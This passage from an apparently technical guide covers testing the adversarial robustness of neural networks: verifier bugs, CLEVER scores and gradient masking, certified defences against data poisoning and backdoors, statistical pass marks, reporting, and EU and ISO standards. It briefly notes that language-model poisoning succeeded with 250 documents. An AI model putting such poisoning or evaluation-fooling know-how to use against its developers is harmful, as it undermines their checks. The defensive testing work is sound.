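At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower than the standard network's. The wide network could still be more robust, because a low certified accuracy may only mean that the network is hard to verify.

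The competition organisers used 60 cases from these networks and two others, and deliberately included many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck solved 33, and the next best tool solved 20. Network size isn't the only obstacle, since α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 cases for a network with 138 million parameters. Some of those cases, though, let the attacker change only one pixel.

Verifiers can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues found that 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. A tool called ACT reported proofs of robustness for all 200 cases involving two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a faulty tool that always answered "robust" could also have got a perfect score.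 ACT gave ten wrong or incomplete answers on other benchmarks.

Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic while the network itself runs with limited precision. Testers should therefore also attack the certified images, since a successful attack within the certified budget would reveal a mistake in the verifier or its settings.

### Lipschitz bounds and the CLEVER score

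Another kind of certificate uses a limit on how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the correct class leads another by a margin m, and each unit of change in the input can shrink that lead by at most L, called a Lipschitz constant. Then no change smaller than m/L can put the other class ahead. For the malware detector with an ℓ∞ budget, m is 0.7 and L is 3, so m/L is again 0.233.

Some researchers design networks so that L is known in advance. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters, for ℓ2 budgets. Scaling the models further raised their clean accuracy but lowered their certified accuracy.

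For an ordinary network, L is very hard to calculate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced CLEVER, a score based on an estimate of L. A script measures the size of the gradient at many random points around the input and records the largest value in each batch. It then fits a statistical distribution to these maxima, uses the distribution's upper limit as the estimate of L, and divides the margin by that estimate to get the score. CLEVER doesn't run an attack, and it works on large ImageNet networks.

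CLEVER's result is an estimate of a lower bound, and Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He gave the example of a network that first rounds its inputs. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with the malware detector that rounds to the nearest 0.05, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Limited numerical precision can have the same effect by accident, and CLEVER gives no warning when it does.

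In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues said that CLEVER is for designers who can see the whole network, and who would therefore know about the rounding and could ignore it when computing gradients, as BPDA does. They added that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and samples widely enough to escape small regions where gradients are misleading. They tested the fix on 100 ImageNet images. The average CLEVER score for the second most likely class was 0.142 without a defence, 0.102 when the network reduced the number of colours and 0.115 when it compressed the images, so neither defence made the network look more robust.

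The reply answers the objection when the tester knows about the masking, but it doesn't prove the estimate, because random sampling can still miss a small region where the network's output changes quickly. CLEVER may be useful for comparing versions of a network, but its scores shouldn't count towards certified accuracy. If an attack succeeds at a distance smaller than the CLEVER score, the score is too high.

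### Certified and measured results on the same benchmark

The best certified results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 are far below the best measured ones. Melis and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 35.84% for their own training method and list 40.39% for SortNet, a network with a built-in limit on L. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders at this budget. The table compares the standard network from the competition with models on RobustBench. Its second row uses averages from Bunzel.

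| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RobustBench leader | 93.68% | at most 73.71% |
| Average of 98 defended models on RobustBench | 87.49% | at most 53.44% |
| Standard network from the competition | 57.19% | 35.49% to 36.83% |

The 33-point difference between SortNet and the RobustBench leader mostly reflects what developers give up to make a proof possible. It doesn't measure the uncertainty about either model, because they are different models. The competition network's robustness is known to within 1.34 points, but the network misclassifies 43% of unaltered images.

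The RobustBench leader is probably much more robust than the competition network. That would be false only if a new attack halved the leader's accuracy. Attacks have done this to many defences, though usually to ones with masked gradients. A buyer who needs a guarantee may still have to accept the weaker model, but certified accuracy is a poor way to choose the model most likely to withstand attacks.

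A small difference in certified robustness between two methods is weak evidence that one is better. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that changing the training seed shifts certified robustness by more than most published methods improve it.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

Certificates can also cover poisoning. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a training method with a guarantee that holds against any set of poisoned examples up to a certain size.

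The method splits the training data into k parts and trains a separate model on each. The k models then vote on how to classify an input. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder. Because the assignment depends only on the example itself, inserting or removing one example doesn't move the others, so it changes only one part and at most one vote. Training must also be repeatable, with fixed seeds and a fixed order of examples, or votes could change for other reasons.

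Suppose 250 models vote on an image, with 150 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other classes. Each vote that switches from "cat" to "dog" reduces the lead of 90 by two, so 45 switches tie the vote at 105 each. If ties go to "cat", inserting or removing up to 45 training examples cannot change the answer. If ties go to "dog", the limit is 44.

Altering an existing example amounts to removing it and inserting another, possibly in a different part. Each alteration therefore counts as two changes, so the guarantee covers only 22 alterations.

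The guarantee also applies when the tester's data is already poisoned. Removing up to 45 inserted examples would not change the answer, so the tester doesn't need a clean copy. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the method also protects against backdoors if the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data. The tester can check this by running the vote on images that contain the trigger.

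The main drawback is lower clean accuracy, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. The last column gives the largest number of insertions and removals at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
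| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | none (below 50% even without poison) |

In principle, training a separate model on each of k parts of the training data can tolerate up to k/2 changes to that data. But on CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 left each model with about 200 images, and the models became so inaccurate that the guarantee covered fewer changes. Nine changes are only 0.018% of the 50,000 training images.

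The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts, this version had 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. It gives no protection against an attacker who can also alter or add images, so a tester can use it only if the threat model excludes those changes.

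Neither version is practical for large language models. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, attacks succeeded with 250 poisoned documents. Tolerating that many would require at least 500 models, each trained on at most 1/500 of the text.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several of the voting models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the voting models need as few examples as possible to learn. Better ways of splitting the data might then add little, and larger guarantees would have to come mainly from models that need less data, as in the version that learns from unlabelled images.

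## Setting pass marks and reporting results

A robust accuracy of 62% may be good enough for one system and far too low for another. To decide whether a score is acceptable, a team needs a pass mark and an estimate of how much the score could vary by chance.

### Choosing the pass mark

The pass mark should depend on how much harm successful attacks would do. If the owner of a malware filter expects 2,000 evasion attempts a year and could cope with 20 successes, the pass mark for the attack success rate is 1%. This assumes that real attackers succeed no more often than the test did, which is optimistic, because an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again. A mark of 0.1% would allow for a higher success rate in practice, but checking that a model meets it would take a much larger test.

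The team should choose the pass mark before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick one that the model already meets. ISO/IEC (2025), a draft international standard on statistical tests of neural networks, requires this. It also requires developers to base the pass mark on the task, the intended use and existing good practice, and to justify it in writing.

Most systems need several pass marks, including one for clean accuracy and one for each goal an attacker might have. Averaging the scores can hide a serious weakness, as happened with AURORA's average score for a network traffic classifier.

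### Sampling error

Suppose a script attacks 1,000 randomly chosen test inputs, and the model is still right on 620 of them. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, so the result is 62%, plus or minus 3 points. With 100 inputs the margin would be 9.5 points, and with 10,000 it would be about 1 point.

If the pass mark is 60%, this result doesn't establish whether the model passes, because the range runs from 59% to 65%. The model would have needed 630 correct answers for the whole range to lie above the mark. If the score stayed at 62%, a test of about 2,300 inputs would be enough. The team should choose the new total in advance. If it keeps adding inputs and stops as soon as the score looks good enough, it gives a weak model many chances to pass by luck.

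This formula fails when no attack succeeds, because it gives a margin of zero. The rule of three covers that case. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 300 attempts the limit is about 1%, because at a true rate of 1% all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The malware filter would therefore have to withstand 300 attempts in a row to meet a pass mark of 1%, and 3,000 to meet 0.1%. A single success in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%. Rewording one attack on one input 300 times doesn't produce 300 independent attempts.

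The pass rule in the ISO/IEC draft leaves this margin out. For a test that counts failures, a system qualifies as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A model that should fail is therefore generally more likely to pass a small test than a large one. With a threshold of 1% and 50 attempts, a model with a true failure rate of 2% would show no failures, and pass, 36% of the time. Comparing the upper end of the range with the threshold is safer.

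The margin of error and the rule of three describe how the same attacks would do on more inputs of the same sort, so they don't cover attacks that the tester didn't try. For example, in Croce and Hein's tests of the k-winners-take-all model, FAB failed on every image that the model classified correctly, which was about 7,900 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. By the rule of three, FAB's true success rate on such images is below 0.04%, but Square Attack succeeded on about 74% of the same images.

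A fail is therefore firmer than a pass, because a better attack could overturn only the pass.

### Comparing two versions

A team often wants to know whether a new version of a model is less robust than the old one. Suppose it runs the same attacks on the same 1,000 inputs and gets these counts:

| | New version right under attack | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right under attack | 580 | 40 |
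| Old version wrong | 20 | 360 |

The old version scores 62% and the new one 60%, each with a margin of 3 points. The heavy overlap between these ranges is not enough reason to dismiss the difference as noise. The evidence for which version is better comes from the 60 inputs where their results differ, since both versions did equally well on the other 940. Of those 60, the new version failed 40 that the old one passed and passed 20 that the old one failed.

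If the versions were equally robust, each of those 60 inputs would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

McNemar statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of newly broken inputs and c is the number newly fixed, so the statistic is 20²/60, or 6.67. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one as high as 6.67 about 1% of the time, so the loss is probably real. Its margin of error is about 1.5 points. It would have been 4.3 if the team had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 inputs.

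The same net loss would be weak evidence of a real change if 210 inputs had broken and 190 had been fixed, because the statistic would be only 20²/400, or 1. Two overall scores can't distinguish these cases, which is another reason to save the result for every input.

Attacks with random starts add some noise to the results, because the model may withstand an attack on a borderline input in one run and fail in the next. The team can measure this noise by testing the old version twice and counting the inputs whose results change. Gradient masking in the new version would be a bigger problem, so the team has to repeat the checks for it on each version.

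McNemar's test compares two particular sets of weights. To show that a new training method is better, the team would have to train several models with each method, because results also vary between random seeds.

### Short tests and long tests

It makes sense to run a short test every day and a full test before a release, because the full test takes too much computing time to run daily and the short one isn't thorough enough to justify a release.

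| | At every model change | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the same 1,000 each time | 10,000, including some never used before |
| Attacks | PGD, 100 steps, one start | AutoAttack, then attacks adapted to the defence |
| Passes through the model | 200,000 | up to about 67 million for AutoAttack alone |
| Poisoning test | none | several poison counts and seeds, if the training procedure has changed |
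| Use of the result | to find changes that did damage | to decide on release |

Under the ISO/IEC draft, developers should check the effect of moving a model to different hardware or software, or to lower numerical precision, as well as the effect of new weights. They must also keep testing the model in service on recent data, more often where the risk is higher. A model that keeps learning in use needs testing on both its old and new data. If the attack library changes, the team should retest the old model too, or it may mistake a change in the library for a change in the model.

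Frequent tests produce false alarms. If a team makes 20 changes that have no effect on robustness and uses the 3.84 cut-off each time, it has a 64% chance of seeing at least one significant difference. With a cut-off of 6.63, which such a change exceeds 1% of the time, that chance falls to 18%. An alarm should lead to a second test on new inputs before anyone looks for the cause.

Slow decline is harder to notice. Ten changes that each lower the score by half a point could all pass the short test and together lower it by 5 points, so testers should compare each new version with the last release as well as with the version before it.

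Using the same test repeatedly also makes its results less reliable. Suppose a team trains 20 equally robust versions of a model, any two of which disagree on about 60 of the 1,000 inputs. The best score will be about 1 percentage point too high on average, because the team picked the luckiest version. Testing that version on new inputs removes this small error.

Tuning a model to the attacks can do far more damage, and testing on new inputs won't reveal it. Developers who keep every change that raises the score under PGD will, even unintentionally, keep changes that make PGD fail, whether or not the model has become more robust. The team can guard against this by withholding at least one attack and some inputs from the developers, much as OpenAI did with half of its jailbreak prompts. The withheld tests become less reliable with use, because each result that reaches the developers can influence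 their next change.

### What a report should contain

A reader who wasn't there has to be able to see what the tester tried and how hard. This is an invented minimum report on the new version from the comparison above:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | attacker has the weights and wants any wrong label; ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
| Pass mark | robust accuracy of 60%, set before testing |
| Attacks and settings | standard AutoAttack; PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts; full settings attached |
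| Clean result | 890 of 1,000 right (89% ± 2) |
| Attacked result | 600 of 1,000 right under every attack (60% ± 3); attacks succeeded on 290 of 890 eligible images (33%) |
| Change since last release | 40 newly broken, 20 newly fixed |
| Seeds | one training run; attack seeds 0, 1 and 2 |
| Cost | 18 million passes, 9 GPU-hours |
| Checks passed | accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 1; doubling the restarts broke no more images; the same script broke an undefended model |
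| Not tested | other norms, rotated photographs, attacks adapted to the defence, poisoned training data, backdoors |
| Decision | undecided, because the range of 57% to 63% includes the pass mark |

The team should decide in advance how to treat a model whose test results are inconclusive. For a security product, it is sensible to count such a model as a fail until a larger test shows otherwise.

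People tend to leave out the compute time and the list of what they didn't test. The compute time matters because nine GPU-hours of attacks are a harder test than nine minutes. The list is probably the most useful line for a buyer, who may care most about a threat the tester never considered. In this example, the missing adaptive attack is a serious gap that the team would have to fill before release.

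A report on a poisoning test should also give the number of poisoned examples and the result of each training run. A report on a language model test should also give the number of attempts per scenario and the judge's error rates.

### What public rules and standards ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers the robustness of high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it for as long as they are in use. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical pass mark and specifies no particular attack or test. It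 leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Article 15 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI built into products covered by Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

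Those standards matter because a system that conforms to an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared.

The most relevant standard for attack tests, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is still a draft. It covers cybersecurity and has clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Developers who can't reasonably use a particular technique may choose another if they justify it in their documentation. The introduction states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory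 agency, similarly warns readers not to treat its list of threats as complete.

Some developers may instead meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate European Union law on the security of digital products. The EU's 2026 amendment restates that a high-risk system that fulfils that law's essential requirements counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers them. A compliant product may therefore not have been tested against any of the attacks in a standard package, so buyers should ask for the test report.

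The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks specifically. It has three parts:

- Part 1 (ISO/IEC (2021)) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods.
- Part 2 (ISO/IEC (2023)) covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.
- Part 3, the draft on statistical methods, was still unpublished in June 2026, when ISO/IEC listed its voting as closed.

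None of them sets a numerical pass mark. Part 3 is strict about procedure, including thresholds fixed in advance and repeated testing, but it has very little on attacks. Its two-sentence subclause on adversarial robustness suggests measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation and lists FGSM and PGD among the possible methods. A developer could follow that advice using only FGSM, and many models with no real robustness would do well. The draft is more careful about a method that, like CLEVER, estimates a Lipschitz constant from samples. It recommends the method only for comparing models, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

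The EU hasn't published any part of ISO/IEC 24029 as a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't create a legal presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

NIST released Dioptra, a free software test platform, in July 2024 to help developers and users measure how attacks degrade a system's performance. Version 1.1.0 followed in February 2026, according to PyPI (2026). In *Motivation*, a page of the platform's documentation, NIST explains that the number of possible combinations makes defences hard to evaluate. Testing every combination of ten attacks, five defences, four network designs and three datasets takes 600 experiments. Dioptra lets a tester swap one of these components without changing the rest of the experiment.

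NIST's *Dioptra* platform is intended for developers, buyers and auditors, among others. It saves snapshots of the components in each experiment and keeps a full history of the inputs, which covers much of the record-keeping that a repeatable test needs. It also accepts existing Python packages as plugins. Version 1.1.0 has user logins but not yet access controls, so a team with confidential models may not want to share an installation with others. Dioptra doesn't set a pass mark, and the tester still has to choose the threat model and the attacks. A badly chosen attack will still give a misleading result, but other people can reproduce and examine it.

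### The value of a standard script

Because there is no official pass mark, many teams will run a standard script such as AutoAttack and compare their score with other people's. The scores are comparable because every model faces the same attacks with the same settings, and developers can't choose settings that make their own model look better. The test needs little skilled labour and gives nearly the same result when someone else repeats it. Standard scripts also catch mistakes, as AutoAttack did for nearly all the published models that Croce and Hein tested.

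Treating a pass as assurance is risky because developers can tune a model to a well-known test script, deliberately or not, and the script's attacks stay the same while attackers learn. Boytsov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble had almost no robustness, but its AutoAttack score would meet almost any pass mark a team might set for that dataset. A buyer who skipped further testing because of that score would have been worse off than one who saw no score.

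A pass mark based on other people's scores may be too low for the product. If the best public model scores 73.71%, a team might set its mark at 70% because that is achievable, even though an attacker who succeeds on 30% of images could make the product useless. Sometimes no available model is good enough, and the team has to limit what the system is allowed to do or add a human check.

A standard script works best as a minimum requirement. A model that fails it shouldn't be released, and a model that passes should go to someone who knows how its defence works and has time to attack it, preferably someone outside the team that built the model. The report should state how many days that person spent, because finding nothing in an afternoon is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in a month.
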